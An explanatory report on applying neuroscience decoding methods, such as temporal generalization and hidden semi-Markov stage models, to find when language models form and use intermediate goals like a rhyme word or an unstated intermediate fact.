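# Using time-resolved brain decoding methods to find staged plans inside language models

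## What would count as a plan formed and carried out in stages?

Time-resolved brain decoding is a group of neuroscience methods for finding out when a particular piece of information appears in a person's brain activity during a mental task, and how long it stays there. Neuroscientists use these methods to break a task into steps, such as locating a stimulus, selecting a response and noticing a mistake. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also go through many internal steps to answer a question, and hardly any of these steps show in the text the models write. Some of the steps may amount to planning. For example, a model writing a rhyme could choose the last word of a line before writing the first, or it could write the line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. A reader can't tell from the finished poem which happened, so finding out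 requires looking inside the model, with some idea of how it computes and what a plan would look like there.

### How a language model computes its next word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they split words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A token's place in the text is its token position. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then changes step by step. The largest models examined in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) have between 62 and 80 layers and vectors of between 5,120 and 8,192 numbers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state.

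A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time, transforms what it finds there. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and leave the rest of it in place. Following Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step, one can write this as

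h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ − 1, i) + a(ℓ, i) + m(ℓ, i)

where h(ℓ, i) is the hidden state after layer ℓ at position i, a(ℓ, i) is what attention adds and m(ℓ, i) is what the perceptron adds. Worked through from the bottom of the stack, the equation makes every hidden state the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: once a layer has written something into it, the information stays until another layer actively deletes it. A hidden state can therefore hold information that no layer will use for a long time, or ever.

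At each position, attention can use information from that position and earlier ones, but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and samples the next token from those probabilities (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The computation from token vectors to probabilities is called a forward pass. To write another token, the model appends the sampled token to the text and runs another forward pass.

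A plan can carry over from one word to the next even though each new run has only the text and the model's fixed weights to work from. The hidden states at each position depend only on the text up to that position, so those at earlier positions come out the same on every run (in practice, the software stores what it needs from them to save time). Anything the model computed at the end of line one is therefore still available, unchanged, at every later position. If a model forms a plan without writing it down, the plan has to be in those hidden states.

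### Two examples

The first example is a rhyming couplet from Ma and Rui. The prompt contains a request for a couplet and its first line, "She felt a sudden sense of fright,". A good continuation is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The most interesting position is the newline between the two lines, where the model has processed the whole prompt but has not yet generated a word.

The second example, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", is a two-hop question, meaning that it takes two facts to answer. Someone working out the answer, Austin, would first identify the state as Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model could do the same, going from Dallas to Texas in one layer and from Texas to Austin in a later one. It could also skip the Texas step if it had learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin in training.

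The examples differ in where their steps would occur. Any plan for "night" has to last over several token positions, with a full forward pass for each word. The model may answer the two-hop question within a single forward pass, in which case any steps would occur one after another across the layers.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

Researchers read hidden states with probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear. To build one, a researcher collects the hidden states at one layer and position over many prompts, labels each with the property of interest, fits the classifier to most of them and tests it on the rest. For the couplet, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyming word that the model would later write, using 1,000 examples for fitting and another 200 for testing. Each probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant for each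 token in the vocabulary and converts the totals into probabilities. Neuroscientists fit similar classifiers to brain recordings and call them decoders.

A good score shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the model extracts it too. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the task needs no planning. A score that rises from layer to layer does not identify a step either. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying individual layers, reported that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, and attributed this to the training objective at the last layer. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also points out that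 the researcher has to choose the property beforehand, so a probe can find an intermediate step such as Texas only if the researcher has already thought to look for it.

Activation patching goes further by changing the hidden state. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the second to confirm that it answers "Rome". In a third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that hidden state carried enough of the difference between the prompts to determine the output.

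The direction of the swap determines what it tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes between putting a state from a working run into a corrupted one, which tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and putting a corrupted state into a working run, which tests whether the original was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a component needs two inputs together, restoring one does nothing, while corrupting either breaks the behaviour. The pattern reverses if either input is enough. A positive result also concerns only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping states between a line that ends in "fright" and one that ends in "fear" can locate the information about the rhyme, but not the information that the model is writing verse, because both prompts share that.

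### Planning, improvising and merely storing

Suppose a probe at the newline after "fright" predicts, well above chance, that the next line will end in "night". The model may be planning, having already settled on "night", or at least on the sound, and writing "and hoped that dawn would end the" because those words lead there. But it may equally be improvising, writing the line word by word and picking a rhyme only at the last position, by attending directly to "fright". The probe can succeed in that case too, because attention at the newline will have drawn in "fright" along with the rest of the line, and a classifier can learn that "night" is a likely ending after "fright". The newline would then hold information that no later step reads from there. Ma and Rui raise this as an alternative explanation of their own probe results.

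Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose a test to distinguish planning from improvising. They examine features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors found by a second network called a sparse autoencoder. A feature must meet two criteria to count as planning. The first, future-token encoding, is that the feature promotes a token the model will write later, called the target. The feature's direction, projected onto the vocabulary, must rank the target near the top. They test the second, precursor influence, by subtracting the feature from the residual stream at an early position and letting the model continue writing. The next token and at least one token on the way to the target must change, and the target must disappear from the output. If a feature encodes the target but has an effect only at the position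 just before it, the feature counts as improvisation.

The test can't always distinguish planning from improvising. If the target word is already in the prompt, the feature may only be tracking the prompt. If the subtraction makes the output nonsense, the words in between will change whether or not there was a plan. Nainani and colleagues label both cases "can't say", and their procedure classified 24 of 60 programming tasks as planning or improvising. They do not claim that the definitions are complete.

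Hanna and Ameisen similarly require two things. The representation of the future word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context that the word fits (backward planning). Their shortest example involves two words. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" rather than "a", and "an" is correct only because "accountant" will follow. They contrast this with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin as early as the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" with or without that representation, so this example lacks backward planning.

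Ma and Rui apply two criteria, one weaker and one stricter, to each layer and position in the model. A layer and position hold a planning-compatible representation if a probe can decode the eventual rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. They form a causally active planning site if replacing the hidden state there with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects the output to that rhyme. In their experiments, planning-compatible representations appeared far more widely than causally active planning sites.

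Even the stricter notion falls short of planning as the other two papers define it. The model could copy the sound of "fright" to the newline and not use it until the last word of the line. A patch at the newline would then change the rhyme, even though the stored sound had no effect on the earlier words. The location of the patch also matters. In one of their runs, Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the word "fright" in an early layer with the one from "fear", and the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear." Patching the rhyme word's own position at such an early layer is close to editing the prompt. The result shows that the model rhymes with the word it reads, which a model that improvises would also do.

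### Four conditions for a staged plan

From these notions one can build a definition that covers both examples. An intermediate goal, in what follows, is either a target the model sets, such as a rhyme, or a result it has to reach on the way, such as Texas. A model carries out a staged plan if:

1. it represents an intermediate goal at some layer and position before the step that serves the goal;
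2. the goal differs from the final output;
3. a later step acts on the goal;
4. altering the goal, and nothing else, alters that step to match.

The two-hop question fits easily. Texas, which is distinct from the answer, Austin, would have to appear in some layer before the model has that answer, and a later layer would have to use it to find the capital. Replacing Texas with California should change the answer to Sacramento. In the couplet, the step that serves the goal is writing the words that lead up to the rhyme, so a new goal at the newline should change those words. A change in the last word alone would not be enough.

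The couplet less clearly meets the second condition, which excludes an output that is simply ready early, because "night" is both the supposed goal and part of what the model finally writes. The goal is still distinct from the output if the model represents only a sound at the newline, which leaves "light" and "sight" open, or if the word "night" shapes a line that could have been written differently. A probe for "night" cannot show by itself whether either is true.

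The third and fourth conditions are separate because one can hold without the other. Ma and Rui note that a representation might influence the output only when a researcher inserts it, and play no part when the model runs undisturbed. Conversely, Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, so altering a goal the model does use may have less effect than expected.

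This working definition is broader than some researchers would accept. Hanna and Ameisen would probably not call the two-hop case planning, because the model writes nothing to prepare for Texas. This report includes the case because it raises the same question of when the intermediate goal forms and when the model acts on it.

### The proposal from neuroscience

Psychologists have asked that question about people since the nineteenth century, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders compared response times in different tasks to work out how long single mental operations take. But response times are indirect evidence and cannot fully distinguish operations that happen in sequence from those that happen at the same time. Brain recordings can provide more direct evidence if they are fast enough.

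Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents produce outside the head. Both commonly take several hundred to a thousand or more readings a second. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It locates activity much more finely, but it typically takes an image only every second or two, and the response it measures takes several seconds to peak. In *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, King and Dehaene (2014) consider fMRI largely inadequate for following how the brain builds and transforms a representation, except in some slow processes. In an MEG experiment they describe, decoders could tell an unexpected sound from a repeated one between roughly 100 and 400 milliseconds after it began, while the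 brain passed through a series of different activity patterns that fMRI would have merged into one slow response.

King and Dehaene argued that decoders applied to such fast recordings can divide a mental task into its successive operations. This report examines a proposal to apply the same methods to a language model, with layers and token positions in place of milliseconds. The aim is to find where "night" or Texas first appears, how long it keeps the same form and where the next step begins. These methods measure activity without changing it, so they can directly provide evidence on at most the first two conditions and the order of events. Testing whether a later step depends on the goal requires patching or some other intervention.

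## How does temporal generalization track mental steps in brain recordings?

In temporal generalization, a method King and Dehaene describe, researchers train a decoder at each moment of a task and test it at every other moment. Suppose a decoder trained on brain activity 100 milliseconds after a sound can detect whether the person expected that sound. If it also works on activity from 300 milliseconds, the brain is probably holding the information in the same pattern. If it fails there while a new decoder trained at 300 milliseconds succeeds, the brain still has the information but in a different pattern.

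### The procedure

In a typical MEG experiment, a trial is a recording of about a second from some 300 sensors. The researcher labels each trial, for example as an expected or an unexpected sound, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the trials into, say, ten groups and set one group aside.
2. For each time t, take the sensor readings at that moment from the other nine groups and fit a linear classifier, w(t). It has one weight per sensor, and the weighted sum of a trial's readings is that trial's score.
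3. Use w(t) to score the trials in the tenth group, first on their readings at time t and then, with the same weights, on their readings at every other time t′.
4. Repeat until each group has had its turn as the test group, and average the results.

Temporal generalization gives a matrix, G(t, t′), with training time on the vertical axis and test time on the horizontal axis. At 256 readings a second, 700 milliseconds of recording require about 180 classifiers and 32,000 scores. The cells on the diagonal, where t′ equals t, show when the information is present. The rest of each row shows how long the pattern found at time t lasts and whether it comes back later.

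Testing a classifier at a time it wasn't trained on still requires held-out trials, because readings from the same trial share noise, such as a slow drift in one sensor. A classifier that had memorized the noise in its training trials could appear to generalize to other moments in them. In *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) therefore never tested a classifier on any part of a trial it had trained on.

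King and Dehaene prefer to fill the matrix with AUC scores instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen trial of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen trial of the other. Suppose w(t) gives two unexpected sounds scores of 2 and 3 and two expected sounds scores of −2 and −3, and labels everything above zero unexpected. It gets all four right. Later, overall activity rises, and the scores become 7 and 8 for the unexpected sounds and 3 and 2 for the expected ones. The classifier now labels all four unexpected, so its accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance level. Its AUC is still 1, because both unexpected sounds still score higher than both expected ones. An AUC well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the classifier consistently ranks the classes the wrong way round. *Microscale organization and separability of upper extremity representations*,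 a study of the human motor cortex, reports both accuracy and AUC. With more than two classes, it computes an AUC for each class against all the others and averages them.

### What the shapes mean

To check what different kinds of brain activity would look like in the matrix, King and colleagues simulated some. Their recipe for the signal at sensor c and time t was

S(c, t) = y · Σ C(g, c) · A(g, t) + noise

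where y is +1 for one class of trial and −1 for the other, and the sum runs over generators, each standing for one or more brain areas. C(g, c) is how strongly generator g shows up at sensor c, and A(g, t) is how active it is at time t. In their chain simulation, ten generators were active one after another. In the sustained simulation, a single generator was active the whole time.

Suppose there are three sensors, each generator reaches only one of them, and the two classes differ at that sensor by 1.2 standard deviations of the noise. The best classifier puts all its weight on that sensor and reaches an AUC of about 0.80. In the sustained case, the first sensor carries the signal throughout, while in the chain the first sensor carries it at 100 milliseconds, the second at 200 and the third at 300.

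| Trained at | Sustained, tested at 100 ms | Sustained, 200 ms | Sustained, 300 ms | Chain, tested at 100 ms | Chain, 200 ms | Chain, 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 ms | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 300 ms | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Both diagonals are 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, so a researcher who trained and tested only at matching times could not tell the two cases apart. Their off-diagonal scores all differ. In the chain, the classifier trained at 100 milliseconds still relies on the first sensor at 200 milliseconds, when that sensor carries only noise. Real patterns usually overlap in part, which gives off-diagonal scores between these extremes.

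King and Dehaene simulated seven kinds of dynamics in all:

| Dynamics | Simulated activity | Generalization matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Three generators, active at well-separated times | Three separate patches on the diagonal |
| Sustained | One generator that stays active | A filled square |
| Chain | Different generators in quick succession | A narrow band along the diagonal |
| Reactivated | A generator that becomes active again later | Extra patches away from the diagonal |
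| Oscillating | A generator that reverses its sign | Patches below 0.5 |
| Ramping | Activity that slowly grows | Slight asymmetry: training late and testing early works better than the reverse |
| Jittered | Activity whose onset varies between trials | A shape blurred in both directions |

The asymmetry in the ramping case arises because a classifier trained on weak, noisy activity learns poor weights, and a clear signal at the test time can't fully compensate for them.

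### Two responses to unexpected sounds

King and colleagues chose their experiment because theory predicted a different shape for each of two brain responses. Nine volunteers heard sequences of five sounds, in which the fifth either matched the first four or differed from them. In some blocks, 80% of the sequences ended with a different sound, so listeners came to expect that ending, and five identical sounds became the rare melody. This let the researchers separate a local surprise, a sound that differs from the one before it, from a global surprise, a melody that is rare in its block.

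Decoders could detect local surprise for about 400 milliseconds, with a peak AUC of 0.70 at 120 milliseconds, but each decoder worked for only about 100 milliseconds on average. The matrix was a diagonal band, as one would expect if an error signal travels from one brain area to the next. For global surprise, the matrix was nearly square, and decoding lasted until the recording ended at 700 milliseconds, with an AUC of 0.66 at 350 milliseconds. This stable pattern is consistent with the brain keeping the rare melody in working memory, though King and colleagues could not tell whether the decoders had detected the content of memory or a process that updates it.

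One part of the local response did not match the simulated chain. A decoder trained at 114 milliseconds had an AUC of 0.71 there but only 0.34 at 200 milliseconds, so the pattern had partly reversed. A single pattern changing sign can't explain this, because decoding would have failed as the pattern passed through zero, yet decoders trained at times in between worked throughout the interval. Perhaps the brain area was first excited and then inhibited, or perhaps the current through it changed direction, since both would produce the same matrix.

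### When has the code really changed?

A low score off the diagonal does not by itself mean that the pattern has changed. Suppose decoders reach 0.80 at time t₁ and 0.60 at time t₂, and the decoder from t₁ scores 0.60 at t₂. That is a large drop, but a new decoder trained at t₂ does no better. The pattern may be the same and merely weaker. Researchers therefore use a conjunction test, which requires the off-diagonal cell to fall below both of the matching diagonal cells:

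G(t₁, t₂) < G(t₁, t₁) and G(t₁, t₂) < G(t₂, t₂)

Myers, Rohenkohl and colleagues (2015), in *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates*, applied the test to MEG and EEG recordings of ten people who watched a stream of tilted striped patches and pressed a button when one matched a remembered angle. The code for the angle on the screen changed by this standard, though some off-diagonal cells that scored below both diagonal cells were still above chance. The code for the remembered angle showed no significant drop. Myers and colleagues suggest that such intermediate scores may arise because a changing pattern and a stable one coexist, or because timing varies from trial to trial and makes a chain of patterns look partly stable.

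The test needs two statistical precautions. First, the training and test data must be independent, or values on the diagonal will be too high and every code will seem to change over time. Second, a matrix has thousands of cells, so the analysis must account for those that pass by chance. In *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) did this by grouping neighbouring cells into clusters and accepting a cluster only if it was larger than almost all the clusters in shuffled data.

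Researchers recorded from single neurons in monkeys that had to remember a location for several seconds and then look towards it. The neural code for the location changed while the cue was visible and shortly afterwards, then stayed stable for the later part of the delay. Some neurons changed their preferred location, and others became active at different times. Yet the distances between the patterns for the eight possible locations hardly changed between the cue and the delay (correlation of 0.91). The monkeys were remembering the same thing in a different pattern. So even a clear pass on the conjunction test shows only that the form of the information has changed, not that the brain has moved on to a new mental step.

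### A rule held in mind and then applied

*The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* (Hebart, Bankson and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment closest to a staged plan among those discussed here. On each trial, each of the 17 participants saw a cue for one of four tasks, such as judging whether an object was manmade or natural. The object appeared two seconds after the cue. The two possible answers appeared 1.5 seconds after the object, in random positions, so participants could not prepare a button press before then.

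Information about the task peaked 100 milliseconds after the cue, faded, and rose above chance again about 200 milliseconds before the object appeared. Information about the object peaked 104 milliseconds after its onset. Task information then rose again, more slowly, starting 242 milliseconds after object onset and peaking at 638 milliseconds. This late information might have been a memory of the cue word, the answer being formed, or the rule for the task.

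The matrix helps to decide among these. It consisted mainly of two blocks, one for the wait before the object appeared and one for the time after, so the pattern changed abruptly when the object appeared. But decoders trained during the last half second of the wait kept working for most of the object period, while those trained earlier worked for only about its first 200 milliseconds. A memory of the cue word would have been present from early on, and participants could not have known the answer before the object appeared. Hebart and colleagues conclude that the participants formed an abstract rule while they waited and then applied it to the object.

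If that is right, the recordings meet the first two conditions for a staged plan, because they show a goal that existed before the step it served and differed from the final answer. The evidence for the other two conditions is weaker. Participants answered correctly 97% of the time, so something in their brains must have carried the rule from the cue to the answer, but it may not have been the pattern the decoders picked up.

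### A moving code for speech

A diagonal matrix may also reflect the way the brain keeps successive items apart. Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022), in *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, recorded MEG from 21 people who listened to two hours of stories containing 50,518 phonemes, the sounds that make up words. A phoneme lasted 78 milliseconds on average, but its features, such as whether it was voiced, could be decoded for about 300 milliseconds. The brain must therefore process several phonemes at once and keep track of their order to tell "pets" from "pest".

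The matrix suggests that the brain does this by moving each phoneme to a different activity pattern by the time the next one arrives. Each decoder worked for only about 80 milliseconds, roughly the length of one phoneme. On average, phonemes at different positions in a word shared only 7.3% of the matrix cells with significant decoding. The same analysis of the audio gave 92.5%, so the movement between patterns comes from the brain and not from the sound. Estimates of how long ago a phoneme had begun, based on the brain patterns, also had a correlation of 0.87 with the true time. However, the decoders were right only about 51% to 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and the result appears only in an average over thousands of phonemes.

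Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, extended the analysis to 54 features of language, from sounds to meaning. Patterns lasted 64 milliseconds for phonetic features, 224 milliseconds for a word's lexical and syntactic features, and 720 milliseconds for syntactic operations. Patterns for more abstract features tended to change more slowly, but those for word form were an exception. They lasted 384 milliseconds, longer than those for the more abstract lexical and syntactic features.

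The same arrangement appears in vision. King and Wyart (2021), in *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant*, used EEG to record 15 people as they watched about 5,000 striped patches, one every 250 milliseconds. The angle of each patch was decodable for about 900 milliseconds, but a single decoder worked for only about 75 milliseconds on average. Between two and five successive patches were decodable at any moment, and their matrices formed parallel bands that did not overlap. King and Wyart then simulated more than 1.5 billion small networks to see which could produce such results. The simplest that did held the information in units that EEG would not detect, while the detectable units signalled only updates. The information may therefore still be present after a decoder stops working.

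### Comparing conditions

So far, the decoders have been trained and tested on the same task. King and Dehaene propose training them in one condition and testing them in another, to find out whether the brain goes through the same steps at the same times. Suppose a task has three steps, A, B and C, which begin at 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds, and a researcher trains a classifier for each. In a second condition, the classifiers would work best at these times:

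| Second condition | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms |
| Step A takes 50 ms less | 100 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms |
| New step after A | 100 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |
| Step B missing | 100 ms | Never | 200 ms |
| B and C in reverse order | 100 ms | 300 ms | 200 ms |

If the second condition adds a mental step at 200 milliseconds, classifiers trained in the first condition all fail during that step. They would also fail during a pause, so the researcher needs to train classifiers in the second condition too and check that they work at that time. A difference in signal strength between the conditions can also mislead the researcher, because classifiers trained on the stronger signal generalize better than those trained on the weaker one.

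The phoneme study gives an example of a change in processing speed. Gwilliams and colleagues trained decoders on all phonemes and tested them separately on short and long ones. If the brain processed both at the same speed, the band of high scores would run at 45 degrees in each case. It ran at 42.3 degrees for the shortest phonemes and 47.1 for the longest, which indicates that the brain processes short phonemes faster. The shift is small, given that the long phonemes lasted three times as long as the short ones.

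Studies of people doing two tasks at once use similar comparisons. *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference* (2015) decoded MEG recordings and found that each task relies on its own sequence of brain processes. *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* trained classifiers on single-task trials and applied them over time to dual-task trials. This gives a time course for each task, but not a full temporal generalization matrix.

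As evidence that the brain can speed up or reorder its steps, King and Dehaene cite studies of rats. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place, so researchers can decode its position from their activity. During sleep, these cells repeat sequences from earlier runs, sometimes 20 times faster, and in awake rats they can also fire in reverse order. In one experiment, while rats were searching for a goal, the cells fired in a rapid sequence representing a path, which anticipated the route the animal then took. This sequence looks much more like a plan than the brain's response to an unexpected sound does, and a decoder trained while the rat was moving would detect it at a different time and speed from the movement itself.

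### A recent study with electrodes on the brain

*All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation* (Frisby, Halai and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 18 patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain before surgery. The patients named 100 line drawings, half of them animals, and classifiers learned to tell the animals from the other objects. Each test used drawings left out of the classifier's training, so it could not succeed by recognizing a particular picture. Accuracy rose to about 0.7 roughly 200 milliseconds after a drawing appeared and stayed above chance for the rest of the 1,650 milliseconds analysed.

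The classifiers worked best near the time point they were trained on. When two time points were far apart, training at one and testing at the other gave lower scores, in both directions, than training and testing at either point alone. Classifiers trained on later time points worked over a longer stretch than those trained on early ones, so the neural code changed quickly at first and then settled.

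This held for voltage and for power across all frequencies combined. The matrix had a different shape when Frisby and colleagues looked only at frequencies above 30 hertz, which neuroscientists think reflect local activity. A classifier trained late worked about equally well at all earlier times, back to when the information first became decodable, but often worked less well at times much later than its training time. Frisby and colleagues infer that some parts of the early pattern drop out as processing continues. The same information in the same brain area can therefore look like a chain or like a partly stable code, depending on which part of the signal researchers analyse.

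None of these matrices shows how many steps there were. Ten patterns in quick succession produce a diagonal band, and so does one pattern that changes gradually. King and Dehaene leave open whether sensory processing is a series of discrete stages or a continuous cascade. The question is harder to answer because timing varies between trials, which blurs any boundaries between stages. Answering it requires a method that looks for the boundaries on each trial separately, such as a hidden Markov model.

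## How are hidden processing stages discovered and timed in the brain?

The statistical models that search brain recordings for stage boundaries build on reasoning that psychologists first applied to response times. In the simplest account, a task consists of stages that run one after another, and a person responds when the last one ends. The response time is then the sum of the stages' durations, so measuring it alone does not reveal how long each stage took.

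### Inferring stages from response times

Donders tried to measure how long a stage takes by subtracting the reaction time for one task from that for another. Suppose people take 220 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, and 300 milliseconds when the colour of the light tells them which of two buttons to press. If the second task adds only identifying the colour and choosing a button, those operations together take 80 milliseconds. This calculation assumes pure insertion, meaning that adding a stage leaves the others unchanged. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, describes testing this by adding the same stage to a different task and checking whether it takes 80 milliseconds there too. He notes that researchers who use subtraction have often tested neither pure insertion nor the assumption that stage durations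 add up.

Sternberg's own approach, the additive-factor method, does not require adding a stage. Researchers keep the task the same and vary two features of it, or factors, that should affect different stages. A factor has selective influence if it changes one stage and leaves the others alone. If factor F affects only stage A, and factor G affects only stage B, then

RT(F, G) = A(F) + B(G)

where RT is the response time and A and B are the durations of the two stages. A change in F must then add the same amount of time whatever the level of G.

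Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, discusses an experiment in which people named the colour of a printed word. The researchers varied how vivid the colour was and whether the word itself named a conflicting colour. Pale ink should make the colour harder to recognize, while a conflicting word should make its name harder to retrieve. With invented numbers, additive effects would look like this:

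| | Vivid ink | Pale ink |
|---|---|---|
| Word agrees with the ink | 600 ms | 650 ms |
| Word conflicts with the ink | 700 ms | 750 ms |

Pale ink adds 50 milliseconds in both rows. If both factors had affected the same stage, their combined delay could easily have differed from 150 milliseconds. The effects in the real experiment were additive.

Sternberg treats additive effects as support for stages, not proof, because they can also arise if a later process starts working on an earlier one's partial results, or if responses can come through alternative pathways. But every alternative model known to produce additive effects still contains distinct processes that the experimental factors influence selectively. Additivity is therefore better evidence that a task involves separate processes than that those processes run in sequence.

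The method measures how much a factor lengthens a stage, but not when the stage begins or how long it lasts in total. It also cannot detect a process that no factor affects. To time the stages of a single trial, researchers need a recording made during the trial.

### Stages as patterns of brain activity

John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University developed HSMM-MVPA to find stages in such recordings. The method combines a hidden semi-Markov model with multivariate pattern analysis, which analyses activity across many sensors or brain locations together. A hidden Markov model describes a system that is always in one of a few states, which an observer must infer from noisy measurements. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, the chance of leaving a state is the same at every moment, so very short visits are the most common. A semi-Markov model gives each state its own distribution of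 durations, which suits a mental stage that usually lasts, say, three seconds.

Anderson, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *The Discovery of Processing Stages*, describe how the group first applied the method to fMRI:

1. Reduce the activity at thousands of brain locations to 20 numbers per image. The group used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of locations that vary most. Their 20 components kept about two thirds of the variance.
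2. Give each stage a signature, which is a typical value for each of the 20 components, and a gamma distribution of durations. A gamma distribution has a single peak and a long tail to the right, so a stage can occasionally last much longer than usual. The signature stays the same in all conditions, but the durations may differ between them.
3. Estimate both by expectation maximization. Starting from a guess, the algorithm works out how probable each stage is at each moment of each trial. It uses these probabilities to calculate better signatures and durations, and repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving.
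4. Do this for models with different numbers of stages and compare how well they predict new data.

Each stage needs 20 parameters for its signature and two for its durations, so a four-stage model has at least 88. Adding stages always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, even if the new stages only capture noise. The researchers therefore fit the model to all participants but one, calculate how probable it makes the remaining person's data, and repeat this for each participant. They accept another stage only if it improves the prediction for significantly more people than expected by chance. With 20 participants, an extra stage that made no real difference would improve the prediction for 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time.

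### The planning stage in mathematical problem solving

Anderson's group applied the method to people solving a class of mathematical problems and found four stages, which they named encoding, planning, solving and responding. They report that planning took longer when a problem required a new solution path, solving took longer when there were more calculations, and responding took longer when the answer needed more keystrokes. Encoding took about the same time for every type of problem, as expected if the problems all looked much alike.

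The names were still only guesses about what happened in each stage, so the group ran a further experiment to test them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Distinct Stages of Thinking Revealed by Brain Activity Patterns*, 80 participants practised particular strategies and then solved problems in the scanner. The experiment varied how much effort it took to find a plan and how much it took to carry the plan out. *Hidden Stages of Cognition Revealed in Patterns of Brain Activation*, which reports the results, again found four stages:

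| Change to the problem | Stage that took longer |
|---|---|
| A less obvious method of solution | Planning |
| More calculations | Solving |
| More difficult movements to enter the answer | Responding |

This follows Sternberg's reasoning but measures each stage directly instead of measuring only the total time. It is good evidence that people have a separate period of planning before they calculate, but it does not show what they plan. A stage is defined by a signature that is the same on every trial, so two people who settled on different solution methods would both be in the planning stage. The method therefore identifies the kind of thinking and not its content, although Anderson told the Association for Psychological Science that "we can tell what they are thinking each second". To show the first condition of a staged plan, a represented intermediate goal, one would also need a decoder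 that could tell plans apart during the planning stage.

### Linking stages to subgoals

Anderson's group then built a computer model that solves the same mathematical problems. They used ACT-R, a theory of the mind that divides mental work among modules. The model's five modules handle vision, retrieving facts from memory, hand movements, holding and transforming the problem, and holding and transforming information about solution methods. A module typically works for 50 to 500 milliseconds at a time, which is too brief for fMRI to follow.

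The model links these brief operations to the much longer stages through subgoals. During each subgoal, the model uses roughly the same mixture of modules for several seconds. The corresponding brain areas should then stay about equally busy, and the slow fMRI response should settle into a steady pattern. On this account, each stage that HSMM-MVPA detects is the time a person spends on one subgoal, and the pattern changes when they move to the next.

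To test this, the researchers ran the ACT-R model on 128 problems and recorded how long it spent on each subgoal. They used these durations in a new hidden semi-Markov model, which fitted the brain data better than the purely data-driven one despite having far fewer parameters. One likely reason is that ACT-R predicted the durations separately for every problem, while the data-driven model estimated them for broad types of problem. Anderson and colleagues conclude more generally that, because there are infinitely many possible hidden semi-Markov models, a search without a theory will find a good approximation at best. However, the better fit is weaker support for ACT-R than it may seem, because the group had partly designed the ACT-R model around the stages they had already found.

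### From steady patterns to brief events

EEG is fast enough to detect much shorter stages, but the voltage pattern during a stage may not be steady. Anderson and colleagues therefore looked for the boundaries between stages. They assumed that each new mental operation begins with a "bump", a brief rise and fall in voltage with a characteristic pattern across the scalp, and that the signal then returns to noise around zero until the next operation. In their model, a bump lasts 50 milliseconds, and the time between bumps varies from trial to trial.

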